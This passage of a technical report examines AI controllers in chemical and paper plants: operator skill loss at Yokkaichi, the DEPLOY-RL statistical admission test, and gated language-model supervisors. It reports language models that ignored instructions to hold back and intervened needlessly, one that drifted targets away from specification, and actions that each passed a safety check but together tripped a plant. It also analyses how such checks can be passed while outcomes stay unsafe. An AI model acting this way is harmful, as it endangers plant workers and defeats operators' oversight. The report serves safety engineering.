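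Plant staff say that the controller can operate both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. This helps it balance heat and level, but a fault could also move both valves the wrong way together. A study of this column that considered only an operator's mistake with one valve would miss this new possibility.

### Handing the column back

Staff said they had no worries about the trial because they could stop the AI and return to normal operation. In normal operation, a person adjusted two valves on this column every 15 minutes, so the backup policy at Yokkaichi depends partly on human skill. The cooling plants, by contrast, could return to fixed rules, and the gas turbine method assumed an automatic backup policy.

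That skill may fade, because a new operator might now work for years without making any adjustments. At the old rate, the operators together made about 35,000 rounds of them a year. Masataka Masutani, a division director at ENEOS Materials, cites the retirement of experienced staff as one of the pressures behind the project. Automation helps with the shortage, but it also removes the practice that would prepare their successors to take over in an emergency.

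CISA and its partners warn about this loss of skill and recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. According to METI, Kansai Electric, a Japanese utility with the same worry about its own automation, adds the reasoning behind each procedure to its manuals. Written explanations help, but operators also need practice running the column by hand. If each of four crews did this for one eight-hour shift a month, the plant would lose only about 4% of its steam saving.

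An operator who takes over also needs to know more than the present level, because a valve may have moved a few minutes earlier, with most of its effect still to come. The control screen should show recent valve movements, the controller's reason for stopping and any faulty measurements. The shift handover should include the same information, especially if the previous crew came close to stopping the controller.

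### Shutdowns and restarts

The 35-day run ended before a scheduled shutdown. Yokogawa's case study says a new, more stable version of the controller went into service in April 2022, after the maintenance. The 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use even after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. Both statements can be true if the plant changes did not require the new version, but the documents do not explain this.

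Maintenance during a shutdown can change how quickly a valve responds or how well equipment transfers heat, so a policy that was safe before the shutdown may behave differently after the restart. The council's guidelines require plants to manage such changes but do not cover the methods. One precaution would be to return to hand-entered settings for the first days after a restart and compare the column's responses with the simulator's predictions.

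Staff are developing another model and say they can return to the current one if the new one fails. That is a useful safeguard as long as the plant hasn't changed much since they approved the current model. After a major modification, both models need checking. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether the controller handles start-up itself or takes over once the column is steady, so four years of operation that included shutdowns are not evidence that it can start the column safely.

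### Why a reactor is a harder case

The plant staff would like to use the controller in the polymerisation process downstream, which they expect to be difficult. On the column, operators had time to adjust valves every 15 minutes and to telephone a colleague when they were unsure. By contrast, the reactor at T2 Laboratories exploded ten minutes after the telephone call about its cooling.

A polymerisation reactor can also become dangerous before its temperature rises, as the simulated one did when unmeasured initiator built up. A limit on each valve would not prevent this, because a long series of permitted settings could still let too much initiator accumulate. The plant would need a limit on the accumulated amount, or on an estimate of it, and an interlock that acted while cooling could still stop the reaction. Four years of steady distillation cannot show whether such a limit is set correctly.

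## Paper machine and Tennessee Eastman plant: thresholds for admitting a controller

At Yokkaichi, engineers and operators judged when the controller was ready to move the valves. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for making that decision once a controller has finished learning. The test sets a threshold for a whole simulated run instead of a single transition, and limits how often runs may fall below it. The possible outcomes are to deploy the controller, to reject it, or to abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge.

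### Two simulated plants

The first plant is a paper machine simulated with a digital twin, a model that engineers fit to one particular plant. It has 18 sensors and 3 actuators, and each 480-minute run makes one production lot. The paper's weight per square metre must stay within 2% of its target, and its moisture within 1.5%.

A 1.5% moisture limit is much stricter if it means 1.5% of the target than if it means 1.5 percentage points. In *Data-Driven Quantification of Operating Regions for Safe Reinforcement Learning Control*, Baek, Yoo and colleagues analysed a year of data from a Korean mill, which may not be the one behind the twin. Typical moisture was 4.66%. With that as the target, the first reading allows 4.59% to 4.73%, and at least a third of the mill's samples fell outside that range. The second allows 3.16% to 6.16%, which is wider than the range of 3.99% to 5.29% that contained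 98% of the samples.

Baek and colleagues call that range the safe zone and suggest using it to restrict a learning controller. They define it by how often the mill ran there, so it measures how familiar the conditions are more than how dangerous they are. They report that quality was 89% lower outside the zone, but their quality score is a bell curve centred on the zone's median, so it has to fall with distance from that median.

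The real hazard is that the sheet tears, which is more likely when the paper is wet and light. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Control for Papermaking Process*, by many of the same researchers, describes a learning controller that let average moisture rise slightly in simulation, from 4.66% to 4.75%, while the pressure in the final dryer fell by 27%. The researchers had not yet tested the controller on the machine.

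The second plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1990. Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues (2001) write in *Self-optimizing control of a large-scale plant* that it was meant to give academics a problem with many of the difficulties that industry faces. Gases react to form two liquid products, and a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor, so a problem in one unit can affect the others. McAvoy and Ye (1994) list standard disturbances in *Base Control for the Tennessee Eastman Problem*, including a change in the feed's composition, the loss of one feed and a sticking cooling valve.

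Interlocks stop the Tennessee Eastman plant if the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, the reactor temperature reaches 175°C, or any of three vessels holds too much or too little liquid (Alhazmi, 2026, *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*). Larsson and colleagues found that the plant is cheapest to run with the reactor at its highest permitted pressure and lowest permitted liquid level. A controller that learns to reduce operating costs will therefore move towards those limits.

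### One score for a whole run

Jang and colleagues run the controller under a chosen set of difficult conditions, such as noisy sensors or slow valves, and give the run a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × relative recovery time)

The violation rate is the share of time outside the limits. The tail risk describes the worst 5% of outcomes, and the relative recovery time is the plant's recovery time divided by the length of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8.

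Unlike the reward in BurnSim, this score doesn't include output or earnings, so the price of paper can't affect what counts as failure. But it lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. With the other two terms at zero, a violation rate of 30% gives a score of 0.85, which passes, and even a rate of 40% passes with exactly 0.8. A 30% rate means 144 minutes of violations in a paper run, or more than 14 hours in a 48-hour run at the chemical plant.

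The other terms would probably not be zero in such a run, but how much they add depends on the definition of tail risk, which Jang and colleagues do not give. If it is the share of the worst 5% of steps that are violations, a run with a 30% violation rate has a tail risk of 1 and scores at most 0.55. If it is how far the plant went beyond its limits, a run with a long, mild violation could still pass.

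Short violations cause the opposite problem because, on the first reading, one minute outside the limits in a 480-minute run lowers the score by only about 0.014. That penalty is reasonable for slightly damp paper but too small for a reactor, where even a moment above 3,000 kPa trips the interlock.

Changing the weights by 20% altered the share of unsafe deployments by about 1.2 percentage points, so the results do not depend heavily on the exact weights. This does not show that a score of 0.8 separates harmless runs from damaging ones. A designer could count any interlock trip as a failure regardless of the score, and keep the score for everything else.

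Counting trips alone would not be enough either. Alhazmi tested a supervisor that followed a table of fixed alarm responses on the Tennessee Eastman plant. It kept the plant running in 99.5% of 192 runs, slightly more than the full conventional control system did. But it violated a limit in an average of 38.8 steps per run, compared with 3.4 for the conventional system.

### Searching for the edge of failure

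A controller may work well in most conditions and fail only when, for instance, sensor noise and valve delay are both high. Testing every combination would take too many simulations, so Jang and colleagues concentrate on the boundary where the score crosses 0.8. After an initial set of runs, a statistical model predicts the score μ for each untested condition, along with its uncertainty σ. The program then simulates the condition with the highest priority:

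priority = −|μ − 0.8| + βσ + γw

The first term favours conditions close to the boundary, and the second favours those where the model's predictions are uncertain. The weight w is higher for conditions the plant is likely to meet in service. Jang and colleagues call the expected mix of conditions the deployment contract, which in their tests was 70% normal operation and 30% stress.

After scaling, the first two terms together lie between −1 and 2. The third can approach 10, because w goes up to 5 and γ rises towards 2 during the search. The program could therefore use up simulations on common conditions whose outcome is already clear. The weighting still helped overall, since removing it raised the share of unsafe deployments from 4.4% to 8.2%.

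### From an estimate to a verdict

A neural network turns the results of the search into a risk estimate, p, between 0 and 1. To allow for the network's mistakes, Jang and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on earlier cases to set a margin, without assuming a particular distribution for them.

The earlier cases are 500 other controllers. Each runs under new conditions drawn from the contract and counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of them. At the 5% limit, a machine making three lots a day could fail about once a week and still count as safe.

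The error for an unsafe controller is 1 − p, and for a safe one it is 0. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, so no more than 49 errors can exceed it. The verdict then depends on p and q:

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| p + q is at most 0.05 | Deploy |
| p is above 0.05 | Do not deploy |
| p is at most 0.05, but p + q is above it | Abstain and use the conventional controller |

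With a margin of 0.01, the test deploys a controller with an estimate of 0.03, abstains at 0.045 and rejects at 0.2.

The margin can jump abruptly. Suppose 100 of the 500 controllers are unsafe, and the network gives some of these an estimate of 0.99 and the rest 0.30. The margin is 0.01 if 49 of them get 0.30, but it rises to 0.70 if 50 do, and the test then can't deploy any controller. The test would have rejected those 50 controllers even without the larger margin, because 0.30 is far above 0.05.

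The example also shows that p can't simply be an accurate failure rate, because a controller that fails in 30% of conditions and has an estimate of 0.30 produces an error of 0.70. For the method to deploy anything, the network must give nearly every unsafe controller an estimate close to 1, unless unsafe controllers are rare.

### Fewer unsafe controllers

The table shows results averaged over the two plants. Coverage is the share of controllers that received a definite verdict, including rejections, so 88.6% coverage does not mean that 88.6% of the controllers were deployed.

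| Method | Unsafe share of deployed controllers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| Model predictive control | 18.7% | 93.2% |
| Robust model predictive control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Group of neural networks with a deployment rule | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |

Averaged over the two plants, DEPLOY-RL's unsafe share was half that of the best alternative in this comparison. It was 3.7% on the paper machine and 5.1% on the chemical plant, where the disturbances are more varied.

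A stricter comparison adjusts every method to 85% coverage. DEPLOY-RL then has an unsafe share of 4.8%, against 7.2% for an older boundary search that ignores how common each condition is. DEPLOY-RL needed 152 simulations per controller, 18% fewer than the older search's 185. The twofold reduction that Jang and colleagues emphasise is relative to less closely related methods.

Removing the option to abstain raised the unsafe share the most, to 16.4%, compared with 12.0% when the program no longer actively chose its test conditions.

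Abstaining is useful only if the conventional controller is safer, and by this score conventional controllers did worse than the learned ones that passed. Jang and colleagues use robust model predictive control as the fallback, which may be safer than the version in the table because its limits are 15% tighter than the real ones. A simulated score also leaves out the years a working plant has run on its existing controller. But an engineer should test the fallback the same way before relying on it.

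### What the 10% guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the measured 4.4%. The guarantee is that the probability of a controller being both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. If a company assesses 100 controllers and deploys 20, of which 8 are unsafe, then 8% of the assessed controllers are both unsafe and deployed. This is within the guarantee, even though 40% of the deployed controllers are unsafe. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes this limit from one on the risk among deployed cases, and recommends the latter when a user wants to deploy only low-risk cases.

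Both kinds of guarantee are averages over many cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people often mistake such a guarantee for a statement about the case in front of them. A plant manager has one controller, and the 10% limit is not the probability that this controller is unsafe given a verdict to deploy.

The average is valid only if the new controller is exchangeable with the 500 earlier ones, meaning it could equally well have been any of them. Jang and colleagues approximated exchangeability by training about 500 controllers with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting points. An engineer who trains 50 controllers and submits only the most profitable one breaks the assumption. At the Tennessee Eastman plant, that controller may well run closest to the pressure limit, so it could be riskier than average.

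The contract must also describe the plant's real conditions. A 10% difference between the two raised the unsafe share from 4.4% to 7.2%, and a 30% difference raised it to 19.4%. Repeated recalibration lowered the 19.4% to 9.2%, but someone first has to notice that conditions have changed. Fitting the test to one plant and using it on the other gave an unsafe share of 12 to 15%.

These results also depend on the accuracy of the simulators. Jang and colleagues advise checking the simulators against the real plant and running a new controller in parallel with the existing one before the new one takes control. At Yokkaichi, the stage in which settings were entered by hand served a similar purpose.

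### A gate on every proposal

DEPLOY-RL evaluates a controller before it starts work. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) instead describes a system that checks each decision during operation, as the safety layer for cooling does with single actions. Every five minutes, a large language model proposes target purities for the two products of a simulated distillation column, and a conventional controller tries to reach them.

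Before a change takes effect, a gate copies the column's state into a simulator and runs it forward for 30 minutes under the proposed targets. It checks nine limits covering purity, liquid levels, flows and actuator range. If the simulated column breaks one, the gate keeps the last targets it accepted. If it has not yet accepted any, the run ends.

In the main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals.

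| What happened when the gate blocked a proposal | Number |
|---|---|
| The specified targets replaced a worse proposal | 318 |
| The specified targets replaced themselves | 221 |
| The run ended for lack of an accepted target | 51 |

Of the 590 cases, 534 occurred because the target for the top product, 99% purity, was also its upper limit. After a disturbance, the column could settle up to 0.063 percentage points above 99%, which counted as a violation. In one operating condition, the gate rejected the specified targets at the start of all 50 runs, so the column never ran.

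Rosenthal's main remedy is a safety margin between the target and the limit. It would remove most of the needless blocks, but it might also let some poor proposals through. The totals imply that at least 262 of the 318 useful corrections involved the same limit, so the gate may have caught many bad targets only because the limit was so tight.

The gate also missed the beginning of a slow drift. When the feed increased by 20%, the language model sometimes took the column's disturbed purity as its new target and followed it further from the specification, in 6 of 10 ungated runs in one operating condition and 5 of 10 in another. Each early proposal was safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted it. The gate contained the damage once the column came near a limit, reducing the near-worst total error in the first condition from 11.5 to 0.77. But by then the last accepted targets had drifted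 too, so holding them could not bring the column back to specification.

Adding one line to the language model's instructions stopped the drift in all ten runs. This was better than containing the drift, but it worked only because Rosenthal had already found the misunderstanding.

The language model's usefulness depended on the task. Without the gate, it moved the column from unusual starting conditions to its targets with about 36% of the error of linear model predictive control. When the column was already on target and the feed changed, its error was about ten times that of linear model predictive control. Rosenthal therefore recommends conventional control for routine disturbances and a gated language model only when the plant needs a new plan. A second language model also had about twice the error of linear model predictive control on disturbances, but it completed too few runs from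 unusual starting conditions to confirm the benefit there.

### Safe steps, unsafe sequences

Checking actions against a longer forecast does not prevent every trip. On the Tennessee Eastman plant, Alhazmi checked actions proposed by language models with a six-hour simulation that started from the plant's exact state and included the ongoing disturbance, which is more complete information than any real plant could supply. Even so, 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip, between 11.6 and 22 hours after they began. Every action carried out had passed the check, but together the actions overfilled or drained the stripper, a vessel that purifies the product.

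In one of these runs, the ordinary controls would have handled the disturbance. The language model took five actions in under six hours, and the stripper level fell low enough to trip the plant later that day. Across the four model configurations, the model intervened in 40 of 60 runs that needed no intervention. Instructions to hold back did not prevent this, so Alhazmi proposes a rule that blocks any intervention while the plant is forecast to stay within limits and on target without it.

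The check made no measurable difference to the main language model, which avoided every trip in 39 runs with or without it. The full conventional control system also avoided every trip, and it made 12% more product. To catch the kind of failure that did occur, Alhazmi recommends checking sequences of actions and comparing the vessels' levels with earlier forecasts. DEPLOY-RL's 48-hour runs are long enough to include all three trips, but a controller that tripped near the end of a run would be certain to fail the test only if any trip counted as a failure regardless of score.
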